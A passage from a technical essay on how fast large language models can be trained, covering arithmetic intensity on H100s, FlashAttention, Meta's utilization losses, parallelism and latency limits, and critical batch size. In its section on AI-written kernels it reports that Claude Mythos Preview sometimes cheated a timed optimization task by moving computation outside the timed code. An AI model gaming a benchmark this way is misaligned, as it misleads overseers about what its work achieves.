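For an H100 at 8 bits, the bend comes at 1,979 trillion / 2 / 3.35 trillion, or about 295 multiply-adds per byte (299 if the peak is rounded up to 2,000 trillion). Erdil and Schneider-Joseph count the minimum traffic for multiplying an I×K matrix by a K×J matrix as IK + KJ + IJ numbers, since the chip has to read both inputs and write the result at least once. For n×n matrices, that is 3n² numbers for n³ multiply-adds. At one byte per number, this gives n/3 multiply-adds per byte, so n must be at least 886, or roughly 900, to reach the bend.

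The answer for BF16 is also 886. Each number takes twice as many bytes, but the chip does half as many multiply-adds per second, so the two changes cancel.

| Operation on an H100 in BF16 | FLOP per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two arrays | 0.17 | 0.06% |
| Attention, if the chip stores every score | about 64 | 22% |
| Multiplying two 512×512 matrices | 171 | 58% |
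| Multiplying two 886×886 matrices | 295 | 100% |
| One chip's share of a wide layer in Llama 3.1 405B | about 3,000 | 100% |

The last row assumes 8,192 tokens and a 16,384×53,248 weight matrix divided among eight chips. Its intensity is ten times what the H100 needs, so memory isn't the main problem for large dense models. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same general conclusion, finding that matrix products in training are usually compute-bound, while normalization and element-by-element operations are usually memory-bound.

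The usual remedy for memory-bound operations is kernel fusion. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a simple one reads its input from HBM and writes its output back. Fusing three successive operations into one kernel keeps the intermediate results on the chip and eliminates two of the three round trips to HBM.

Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to keep chips busy. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 multiplies matrices of 7,168×2,048, which are large enough, but it only receives the tokens that the model sends to it. At 8 bits, an expert needs about 360 tokens at a time to reach 295 multiply-adds per byte. Each token uses 8 of 256 experts, so an average expert gets one token in 32, and the chips have to pool about 11,600 tokens to give each expert enough. Pooling solves the memory problem, but it requires sending tokens between chips, which makes communication a problem instead.

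### How little data can a matrix product move?

The count of 3n² assumes that everything fits into fast memory, so the chip reads each number only once, but large matrices don't fit. In 1981, Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung proved that if fast memory holds S numbers, multiplying two n×n matrices in the standard way requires moving at least on the order of n³/√S numbers, however the operations are arranged.

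A later proof makes the reason easier to see. Divide the computation into phases, in each of which the chip moves S numbers in or out of fast memory. During a phase it can work with at most 2S numbers from each matrix, the S that were there already and the S that it moves. A theorem from geometry says that multiply-adds using a entries of one input, b of the other and c of the result can number at most √(abc). (A box has the same property: its volume is the square root of the product of the areas of three adjoining faces.) So a phase contains at most (2S)^1.5 multiply-adds, the whole product needs at least n³/(2S)^1.5 phases, and the traffic is at least

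S × n³/(2S)^1.5 = n³ / (2√2 × √S)

apart from a small correction for the last, incomplete phase. More careful proofs have since raised the bound to about 2n³/√S. That is practically what a chip achieves by keeping a t×t block of running sums in its fast memory, since this takes 2/t numbers per multiply-add and t can be almost √S.

So there is no better order of operations left to find for standard matrix multiplication. The H100 doesn't really need one, at least for its traffic with HBM. Its 50-megabyte cache could hold 12.5 million four-byte sums, which would allow an intensity of about 1,770 FLOP per byte, six times what the chip requires.

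The same bound applies inside the chip, between the shared cache and the 132 processors, and is much tighter there. Kernels for the H100 often give each processor a block of 128×256 sums. The processor must then read 1/128 + 1/256 = 0.0117 numbers per multiply-add, only 6% more than the minimum of 0.0110 for the 32,768 sums it stores. Even so, each processor must read 48 bytes per cycle to run at full speed. Across the chip, that is 11.6 terabytes per second, 3.5 times what HBM delivers.

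Good kernels are slightly further from the limit on speed than from the limit on memory traffic. Tri Dao, the computer scientist behind FlashAttention, wrote in 2023 that optimized matrix products reach 80–90% of a GPU's peak. A training run consisting only of these products would have an MFU of 80–90%, so a run that starts at 40% can realistically speed up by a factor of at most 2.0 to 2.25, rather than the 2.5 that 100% MFU would give.

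### FlashAttention

Attention used to run much further below a chip's peak speed than other matrix products, and programmers have narrowed that gap in four steps since 2022. Attention scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a *query* vector from one token and a *key* vector from the other. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' *value* vectors.

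For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, one layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 128 sets of 8,192² attention scores, which take up 17 gigabytes in BF16. A straightforward program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to combine the values. At an H100's memory bandwidth, these four transfers take 20.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 4.4.

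FlashAttention avoids storing the scores. As *AVO* (2026), a paper about using AI agents to improve attention kernels, explains, it works through the keys block by block and keeps only a running maximum, a running sum and a running output for each query. The maximum is there because exponentials overflow easily, so programs subtract the largest score before they compute them. Suppose the maximum so far is m, the sum is ℓ and the output is O. A new block has scores s₁, s₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, and it raises the maximum to m′. The program then computes

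ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′)

O′ = e^(m−m′) O + Σ e^(sⱼ−m′) vⱼ

After the last block, FlashAttention divides O by ℓ, which gives the same result as ordinary attention apart from rounding. In the backward pass, it recomputes the scores instead of reading them from memory. This takes more arithmetic but less time, because memory access was the bottleneck.

| Version | Main change | Share of 16-bit peak |
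|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | Works in blocks and never stores the scores | 25–40% on the A100 |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | Less arithmetic outside the matrix products, better division of work within the chip | up to 73% on the A100, but 35% on the H100 |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | Computes the softmax of one block during the matrix products of another | up to 75% on the H100 |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | Replaces some hardware exponentials and skips most rescaling | up to 71% on the B200 |

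FlashAttention-2 came close to the practical limit on the A100 but reached only 35% utilization on the H100. The H100's matrix units can run while other parts of the chip do other work, and FlashAttention-2 didn't take advantage of this. FlashAttention-3 roughly doubled the speed on the H100, but this mostly restored the utilization that programmers had already reached on the A100, so software gains of this kind can't be multiplied together from one chip generation to the next.

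Blackwell then moved the bottleneck again. *FlashAttention-4* notes that matrix throughput rose from about 1 to 2.25 quadrillion FLOP per second between the H100 and the B200, while the number of units for exponentials and the bandwidth of the memory inside each processor stayed the same. In the forward pass, with vectors of 128 numbers, each score takes 512 FLOP of matrix arithmetic and one exponential. Each processor in the H100 can do 4,096 FLOP per cycle, enough for 8 scores, and compute 16 exponentials. Each processor in the B200 can do 8,192 FLOP per cycle, enough for 16 scores, but still compute only 16 exponentials. The exponentials now take as long as both matrix products together, so any delay in one holds up the other.

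FlashAttention-4 therefore computes some exponentials as polynomials, using the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the tensor cores do this, which is probably a mistake, since they only multiply matrices.) It also rescales the running output only when the maximum has risen enough to matter. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri et al., 2026) reports speeds of up to 1,613 trillion FLOP per second with these changes.

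Software can still make attention somewhat faster. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) improved average throughput by 7.3% over 24 test cases, apparently compared with FlashAttention-4. In the causal form that language models use, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, their forward pass was 1.5% slower and their backward pass 8.0% faster. The backward pass does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so attention would take roughly 5% less time. Attention scores make up less than a tenth of the computation in Llama 3.1 405B at 8,192 tokens, so training would be about half a percent faster overall, or perhaps slightly more. The gain would be larger for longer sequences.

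### Where the rest of Meta's time went

Meta measured only 41% of peak, although matrix products reach 80% and good attention kernels over 70%. Meta published enough about the run to roughly explain the gap. It split each layer across the eight chips of a server, split the 126 layers across 16 groups of chips, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different parts of each batch. By NVIDIA's operation count, one layer's work on one 8,192-token sequence would take each chip 21.8 milliseconds at peak speed. At the 400 trillion FLOP per second that Meta measured, it took about 54 milliseconds.

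| Item, per layer and sequence | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Useful arithmetic at peak speed | 21.8 |
| Kernels that reach 80% of peak | 5.5 |
| Communication within the server | up to 4.2 |
| Element-by-element operations | about 1.3 |
| Idle pipeline stages | about 3.8 |
| Communication between copies of the model | up to 3.0 |
| Unexplained | about 14 |
| Measured | about 54 |

Chips within a server have to communicate because each layer is divided among them. Each chip computes only part of a sum, so the chips have to add up their results, an exchange called an all-reduce. Kundu and colleagues describe a division in which each half of a layer needs one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, or four per layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that with N chips, each chip must receive at least 2(N−1)/N numbers for every number in the result. For eight chips and 8,192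 tokens, that comes to 1.9 gigabytes per layer. NVIDIA's figure of 900 gigabytes per second includes both directions, so the transfer takes 4.2 milliseconds at 450 gigabytes per second each way.

Software can hide much of the time spent moving data between chips by doing arithmetic during the transfers, so only the part that doesn't overlap slows training. *LLMQ* describes an unusually difficult case, because recent gaming cards can't send data directly to each other. Its software routes the data through the computer's main memory using the GPU's separate copying hardware, which leaves the processors free to work on the next layer.

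Idle pipeline stages come from dividing the model by depth. The last group of chips has nothing to do until the first sequence has passed through the 15 groups before it, and the first groups run out of work before the last ones finish. With p stages and m sequences per step, the idle time adds a fraction (p−1)/m to the useful time. For Meta's 16 stages and 16 sequences this would be 94%. Interleaving reduces it. Each group takes v smaller pieces from different depths of the model instead of one large piece, so the next group can start sooner, and the fraction becomes

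(p − 1) / (v × m)

Each of Meta's groups had about eight layers. If a group handled its layers one at a time, v was 8 and the idle time added 12%.

This also explains most of the drop from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip when Meta doubled its cluster. The batch stayed the same size, so each copy of the model had 16 sequences per step instead of 32, and by the formula the idle time rose from 6% to 12%. That alone would have lowered the rate to about 408. (Larger clusters run into this and other limits sooner or later, whatever the software.)

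Element-by-element operations add little time. Reading and writing one chip's share of the widest intermediate result takes 0.07 milliseconds, so 20 such passes add only 1.3 milliseconds. A smaller model would spend a larger share of its time on these operations, because matrix products shrink faster than element-by-element work as models get smaller.

The remaining 14 milliseconds are the weak point of this budget because they are larger than any loss listed in it. Some of that time probably went to throttling at the power limit, which software can do little about. Some must come from every chip having to wait for the slowest one at each exchange, and from some stages having slightly more work than others. The attention kernels of 2024 were also below 80%. Meta did not publish how large each of these losses was.

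Failures also leave chips idle. Over 54 days of training, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, most of them due to faulty hardware. The run was still productive more than 90% of the time. In 2025, Google reported that the TPUs training Gemini 2.5 were computing for 93.4% of the run. A chip counts as computing however slowly it works, so this figure isn't an MFU, but it does suggest that better recovery from failures could now save only a few percent.

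If software hid all communication, removed all the idle time and somehow eliminated the unexplained part, the layer would take 28.6 milliseconds, and training would be 1.9 times as fast. ByteDance's 1.34x speedup with MegaScale is a better guide to what a good engineering team can do in practice.

### Kernels written by AI

AI systems now do some of this engineering. In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. One of its tasks was to choose the block sizes for a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve's rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, and this reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. (AlphaEvolve also found new ways to multiply small matrices, but those would reduce the amount of computation, not the idle time.)

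Making the kernel 23% faster cut training time by only 1% because the kernel accounted for a small part of that time, an example of Amdahl's law. If the kernel takes a fraction p of the training time and becomes 1.23 times as fast, the run gets shorter by p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.19p, so a saving of 1% means that p was about 5%. Saving 1% is well worthwhile on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, but Google would need many more improvements like this one to make training even 20% faster.

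Anthropic has published much larger speedups. Whenever it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. How can a language model speed up training 52-fold when Meta's engineers had at most a factor of 2.5 left?

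The system card for Claude Opus 4, a report that Anthropic published with the model, describes the task as optimizing a "CPU-only small language model training implementation". The task involves no GPUs, matrix units or network. Results are compared with an expert's solution that is 4 times as fast as the starting code, which Anthropic considers equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Anthropic's system cards don't describe the starting code any further.

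If the fastest version did the same computation in the same number format, the 52-fold speedup means the starting code used at most 1/52, or 1.9%, of the CPU's peak, because the fastest version can't have exceeded 100%. Such low utilization wouldn't be unusual for simple code. On a CPU with eight cores, each of which can process eight numbers with one instruction, a plain loop that runs on one core and handles one number at a time uses at most 1/64 of what the chip can do. Anything that made the computation smaller, such as removing repeated work, would add to the speedup without improving utilization.

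Meta's run started at 41% of its chips' peak speed, so to become 52 times as fast on the same chips, it would have to run at 21 times their peak. *When AI builds itself* warns in a footnote that the result "should not be read as a real-world training speedup" and that its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

Comparing models on the same task is more informative. Claude Opus 4 averaged 3.0x, below the expert's 4x. The system card for Mythos Preview lists 16.5x for Opus 4.5, 34x for Opus 4.6 and 51.9x for Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 describes the task in the same words as the first card, so the models seem to have become much better at this kind of work within a year. In some attempts, Mythos Preview cheated by moving the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. Anthropic says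 it excluded all attempts that failed its validation checks.

AI systems that optimize kernels could help more on new chips than on well-tuned ones. The H100 came out in 2022 and FlashAttention-3 in 2024, and in between, many users ran attention at about half the speed the chip could reach. Blackwell was announced in 2024, but FlashAttention-4 didn't come out until 2026. DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimize a kernel from months to days. If AI systems can do this reliably for new hardware, labs will get the utilization that good software allows much sooner after each launch, though the speedup still can't exceed 1/MFU, whether AI or people write the kernels.

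## How short can a training run be if chips are unlimited?

A lab with well-tuned software can still finish sooner by using more chips. Utilization falls as the cluster grows, though, because each chip does less arithmetic between exchanges of data. Some operations also have to wait for others, so adding chips cannot shorten a run below a certain minimum duration.

### Four ways to split the work

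Data parallelism divides the batch. Each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and processes different sequences, and the groups add up their gradients before each weight update. Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices within a layer, so the chips must add up their partial results with an all-reduce several times per layer. Pipeline parallelism gives successive layers to different chips, which pass on one vector per token. Expert parallelism, which applies only to mixture-of-experts models, puts the experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.

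Meta combined the first three for Llama 3.1 405B. The last column of the table lists estimates of how much data each chip received per training step.

| Method | What it divides | What the chips exchange | Gigabytes per chip and step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients and updated weights, once per step | about 19 |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices in a layer | Partial results, four times per layer | about 240 |
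| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | Each token's numbers, between stages | about 8 |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in a layer | Each token's numbers, to and from its experts | none (dense model) |

Tensor parallelism causes about 90% of the traffic, which is why Meta kept it within a server, where the links are fastest.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that this list is complete, because a single matrix product can only be cut along the batch or along the width of the layer, and any further splitting has to give different matrix products to different chips. They also show that combining the methods works best. In a large dense run, total traffic is lowest if the numbers of copies and pipeline stages each grow with the fourth root of the number of chips, and tensor parallelism grows with the square root. With 16 times as many chips, a lab would use twice as many copies,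 twice as many stages and four times as many chips per layer.

However the work is split, each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each training step needs the weights from the step before. Pipelining keeps chips busy by giving them other tokens to work on, but it doesn't get any one token through the model sooner.

### When the pieces become too small

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how far training can scale by simplifying the transformer to a stack of blocks with two weight matrices each. They left out attention scores and element-by-element operations, and assumed that chips never fail and that tokens spread evenly over the experts. Most of these assumptions make their limits optimistic.

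They then asked how small a piece of work can get before moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a server holds a d × d piece of a weight matrix and processes b tokens at a time. For each block, it does 6d²b multiply-adds in the forward and backward passes and receives about 8db numbers from other servers. The two take equally long when

d = 4C / (3 × network bandwidth)

where C is the server's multiply-adds per second and the bandwidth is in numbers per second. For a server with eight H100s, d is about 26,400. The server also has to read and write its running sum of gradients for every piece, and HBM can only keep up if b is at least 591 tokens. The smallest efficient piece is therefore 26,400² × 591, or 4.1 × 10¹¹ multiply-adds, which takes the server about 104 microseconds.

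An efficient pipeline needs about twice as many pieces per batch as there are blocks. Each piece takes six matrix products per block, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With L blocks, a training step therefore takes at least

12 × L × 104 microseconds

With 100 blocks, each step takes 0.125 seconds, so three months allow about 63 million steps, or 250 trillion tokens at 4 million tokens per batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computation. Under this rule, the largest model that could be trained in that time would have 12.6 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the 6ND formula, about 500 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B.

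Their full simulation, which searches for the best way to split each run, gives the same limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for dense models on H100s. They define the limit as the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. The A100's limit is slightly higher, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, although it is a much slower chip. The H100 improved on the A100's arithmetic more than on its memory and links, so each piece of work has to be larger to keep the H100 busy.

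Larger clusters still train faster beyond this cliff, but each added chip contributes less speed. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilization is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Training ten times as fast would then take about 20 to 30 times as many chips.

Epoch AI's 2024 summary of the paper, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, projected that the largest runs would reach the cliff in around three years. By its own figures, this should take closer to four, because compute would have to grow 400-fold, from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at an assumed rate of four to five times a year.

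### The latency floor

A laboratory can buy more bandwidth, but every operation also takes some time to start and finish, however little data it involves. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured about 4.5 microseconds for the smallest matrix products on an A100 with NVIDIA's standard software. Sending a message between servers takes at least another microsecond or so, and combining results among the eight chips of a server takes about 10. They settled on 9 microseconds per matrix product for computing and communication together.

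Each block has two matrix products that must happen in sequence in the forward pass, and two more in the backward pass. (The gradients for the weights can wait, because the layer before doesn't need them.) A step therefore takes at least 4 × L × latency, and a run with D tokens in batches of B takes at least

minimum time = (D / B) × 4 × L × latency

With 100 blocks and 4-million-token batches, each step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The largest dense model trainable in three months would then have about 440 trillion parameters and need about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this the latency wall. Both limits are rough, because the FLOP limit grows with the square of B / (L × latency), where B is the batch size and L is the number of blocks. Tripling the latency would cut the FLOP limit to a ninth.

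The formula also gives a minimum for a model that already exists. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and its 15.6 trillion tokens make about 975,000 batches of 16 million. So

975,000 × 4 × 126 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4,400 seconds, or about 74 minutes.

The real minimum is higher, partly because Meta started with smaller batches. Llama's layers also have a longer chain of operations than the simplified blocks: four products involving weights and one attention operation in each of the forward and backward passes. If each of the five operations takes 4.5 microseconds and each of two exchanges between chips takes 10 microseconds, the minimum is about 2.9 hours. That is more than 600 times shorter than the 78 days calculated from Meta's GPU-hours.

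A training run anywhere near 74 minutes long would be extremely expensive. Doing 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time would take 8.7 million H100s even at 100% utilization, and they would draw 6 gigawatts and cost about $260 billion at the 2023 price. The actual number of chips would have to be much larger, because most of them would be idle most of the time.

The shortest run possible before utilization falls is a more useful number. With Llama's 126 layers, the 104-microsecond pieces give 975,000 × 12 × 126 × 104 microseconds, or about 1.8 days, on roughly 250,000 H100s at full speed. This is probably also too optimistic, because a piece has only 591 tokens and Llama's sequences have 8,192. The chips would have to split each sequence and exchange extra data for attention, which the simplified model ignores. Still, the estimate suggests that Meta's run was limited by the number of chips and how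 well Meta used them, and was far from the limits of parallel training.

None of this makes a chip do more arithmetic per second or per joule. At best, ten times as many chips finish the run in a tenth of the time and use the same total energy.

### Why batches can't grow forever

The minimum time depends on the batch size because larger batches mean fewer steps. If Meta could have used batches of 160 million tokens and needed no extra data, the minimum would have fallen from 74 minutes to seven. Whether larger batches need extra data depends on how noisy the gradient is.

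The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the true gradient, the average over all possible text. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much a better estimate helps. Let G be the true gradient, Σ the variation of the gradient between examples, and H the curvature of the loss. Averaging over B examples divides the variance by B. A step of size ε then changes the loss on average by

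−ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the progress from going downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, and noise makes it larger. With the best choice of ε, the loss falls by

largest possible improvement / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

If the curvature is the same in every direction, the noise scale B_noise simplifies to tr(Σ)/|G|², the variance of a single example's gradient divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Doubling the batch size B almost doubles the progress per step when B is much smaller than B_noise, but mostly wastes computation when B is much larger, because the gradient estimate is already good. The noise scale tends to rise during training because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves.

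Over a whole run, the same trade-off becomes

tokens needed = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

D_min is the smallest number of tokens needed to reach a given loss, and S_min is the smallest number of steps. The critical batch size, B_crit, is D_min / S_min. Training at B_crit takes twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. A batch a tenth as large needs only 10% more tokens than the minimum but 11 times the minimum number of steps. A batch ten times as large as B_crit needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens and saves less than half of the steps taken at B_crit.

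McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition, language modelling and the computer game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about an order of magnitude, even though they say its derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". But an error that large in the batch size could make the estimated minimum training time wrong by the same factor, so the theory alone isn't precise enough to show how short a run can be.

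### How the critical batch size grows

Early work related the critical batch size to the loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph adopted this relation, reasoning that the closer a model is to the true distribution of text, the more text it takes to detect the remaining difference. They estimate that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of training computation, so a run with a million times as much computation could use batches only ten times as large.

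Newer measurements are more encouraging. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models, varying the model size, amount of data and batch size. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of loss against training tokens and read off the number of tokens needed to reach a target loss. The critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and didn't depend on model size. It tracked the loss only among models of the same size or with the same number of tokens per parameter. If the data grows with the square root of computation, as in the 20-tokens rule, the critical batch size grows with about the fourth root of computation.

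Their results also show that loss rises gradually as batches grow beyond the best size. They trained a 610-million-parameter model on a fixed number of tokens and got the lowest loss, 2.563, with batches of 252 sequences. Batches four times as large raised the loss to 2.592, and batches 32 times as large raised it to 2.891.

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute had found almost the same growth rate with a different training method. The Kempner Institute's *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* presents larger batches as a practical way around Epoch AI's latency wall. As Bergsma and colleagues report it, the formula for a 302-million-parameter model is

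B = 22.91 × D^0.47

in tokens, where B is the batch size that needs 20% more data than the minimum. For Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 36 million tokens. By the trade-off above, a 20% penalty means B is a fifth of B_crit, so B_crit would be about 180 million tokens. The table shows what that would mean for Llama's minimum time, with 9 microseconds per matrix product and the simplified blocks.

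| Batch size (tokens) | Training data (trillion tokens) | Steps | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 15.6 | 975,000 | 74 minutes |
| 36 million | 17.2 | 470,000 | 36 minutes |
| 180 million | 29 | 160,000 | 12 minutes |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 79,000 | 6 minutes |

A batch about twice the size of Meta's would halve the minimum training time for 10% more computation, but cutting it from 36 minutes to 12 would then take two thirds more computation. These numbers are extrapolated from a small model to one over a thousand times as large, so they could easily be several times too high or too low.

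Another recent approach gives a sense of the uncertainty. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, models the loss as a sum of separate terms for the model's size, the batch size and the number of steps:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ

Here M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of steps, and the other letters are constants fitted to 246 groups of training runs. The last term depends only on the number of steps, so in this model, too, no batch is large enough to make up for too few steps. The best batch size for a fixed amount of data, D, is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. For Llama's data that is about 20 million tokens, close to what Meta used, but a formula that Schaipp derives from DeepSeek's earlier work gives about 100 million. On one of his two datasets, Schaipp's fit also puts E, the loss that no model can avoid, at practically zero, which is implausible because real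 text is never perfectly predictable.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, also affects how large a batch can usefully be. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tests an optimizer that keeps the weights on a sphere of fixed size. With 10.4 billion training tokens, it reached almost the same loss at every batch size from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. For that much data, the Kempner formula puts the 20% penalty at a batch size of 1.2 million tokens, so this optimizer may tolerate somewhat larger batches. The comparison is loose because one result measures loss and the other measures extra data.

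Batch size can change during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measures the critical batch size during the training of OLMo, a family of open language models. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, with a similar pattern at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rose, the researchers trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss in 43% fewer steps, which would lower the latency floor by the same proportion. They measured the critical size directly because they found the assumptions behind the gradient-noise estimate, which GPT-3's developers had used, too strong to rely on.

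Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. With the Kempner growth rate, Epoch AI found that the utilization cliff moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With DeepSeek's faster growth rate, it moves to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. If the square-root measurements hold for models far larger than any tested so far, the original cliff looks too low by about two orders of magnitude.

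### What happens on real clusters

Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues measured these effects on up to 2,048 H100s in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a form of data parallelism that saves memory by having each chip store only a slice of the weights and collect the rest when it needs them. Every chip processed two sequences per step, so the batch size grew in proportion to the number of chips.

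Up to 128 chips, the software could overlap most of the communication with arithmetic. From 128 to 2,048 chips, throughput per chip fell by 37%, so 16 times as many chips gave only ten times the total throughput. Power per chip fell by only 6%, from 658 to 620 watts, so the cluster did about a third less work per joule.

Much of this loss came from the way Fernandez and colleagues split the model. When they added tensor parallelism on 2,048 chips, throughput rose by 53%, while power draw rose by only 30 watts per chip. That brought throughput per chip back to about 96% of its level on 128 chips. The 37% loss is therefore a good measure of the effect of a poor split, but most of it can be avoided on a cluster that size.

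The batch size is harder to fix. At 2,048 chips, each batch held nearly 17 million tokens, about as many as Meta used for a model almost 60 times as large. By the Kempner formula, training with a batch that size would take about 20% extra data even in a run of 3 trillion tokens, and a higher percentage in a shorter run.

Fernandez and colleagues also kept the batch fixed at 32 sequences, as a laboratory would if it only wanted to finish sooner. Going from 16 chips to 256 lowered MFU from 40% to under 15%, even with the best way they could find to split the work, so 16 times as many chips made training less than six times as fast. Because the batch is very small, the decline starts at far fewer chips than it would in a frontier run, but it has the same cause as the utilization cliff.

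Faster chips make the problem worse. With the best split for each chip, MFU was 60% on A100s and 41% on H100s. The H100's peak speed is 3.2 times the A100's, but because of the lower MFU, training was only about 2.2 times as fast.

### Ways to lower the floor

Making the model wider and shallower shortens the chain of layers directly. With half as many layers, each with twice as many parameters, the minimum time halves. The efficient limit in FLOP rises fourfold. The trouble is that nobody seems to know how much quality this would cost at large scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph could only fit a curve to the models in an earlier study, whose designers hadn't tested whether their choice of depth was best:

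L = 3.67 × (N / 1 million)^0.27

The fit gives 120 layers for a model with 405 billion parameters, and Llama has 126. Current practice follows the curve closely, but that isn't evidence that a shallower model would be much worse.

A laboratory can also train a smaller model on more data. Bergsma and colleagues found that this can be faster when batches are large, because more data allows larger batches and each step takes less work. In their experiments, a 266-million-parameter model trained on 80 tokens per parameter took less time and computation than a 610-million-parameter model trained on 20. But they assumed that a larger model takes proportionally longer per step. With enough chips to compute each layer almost instantly, training time would depend only on the number of steps, and a large model trained on less data would finish first. Real clusters fall between these two cases, and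 are currently much closer to the one Bergsma and colleagues assumed.

DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, reduces communication between copies of the model. Each copy trains on its own for hundreds of steps. The copies then average their changes, apply the average to a shared set of weights and continue from those weights. In the original experiments with eight copies, DiLoCo worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Charles and colleagues (2025) studied DiLoCo's scaling laws and found that it compares better with ordinary training as models grow and works well with larger batches.

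For a run like Meta's, DiLoCo would save less than the factor of 500 suggests, because it reduces only the communication between copies. That communication made up about 19 of the 267 gigabytes each chip received per step, and took at most 3 of the 54 milliseconds per layer and sequence. Each copy still works through its layers and steps in order, so DiLoCo lowers the latency floor only to the extent that it allows larger batches. Its main benefit is that the copies can be in different data centres connected by slow links, which makes it easier to find enough chips and power for one run.

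Better hardware could move the utilization cliff much further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to an H100 cluster, again for dense models and three-month runs.

| H100 cluster | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All latencies ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links between servers as fast as within them | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth, latencies ten times shorter | 9 × 10³¹ |

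Either improvement alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20, because the other bottleneck then becomes the limit. Together they help by a factor of about 2,500.

The racks that laboratories use in 2026 have already gone some of the way. NVIDIA's GB200 system connects 72 chips with fast links, where an H100 server connects eight. The two bandwidth conditions from the paper combine into

shortest efficient piece = 16c² / (9 × n × w² × m)

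where n is the number of chips with fast links between them, c is each chip's multiply-adds per second, w is its bandwidth to the outside and m its memory bandwidth in one direction, both in numbers per second. Having nine times as many chips in the group shortens the piece ninefold, and memory that is 2.4 times as fast helps further. But the chips are 2.5 times as fast as H100s in BF16, which lengthens it 6.4-fold. With the same 400-gigabit network link per chip, the result is about 31 microseconds instead of 104, and the cliff moves to around 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The later GB300 doubles the network link, which would cut the piece to about 8 microseconds. At that point latency becomes the bottleneck, and the efficient limit is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This treats a whole rack as one large chip, so the real gains are probably smaller.

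Latency has hardly improved. According to Epoch AI, it has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017. Software can reduce it, for example by running many layers in one long-lived kernel instead of starting a new one for each operation. But about half of the 9 microseconds is communication, so even a kernel with no overhead would only halve the floor. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider 0.9 microseconds a generous lower bound with links similar to today's, because that is only a few times as long as a chip takes to read its own memory once. At that latency, the simplified version of Llama's run would take at least seven minutes.

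## Can the same training be done with fewer multiplications?

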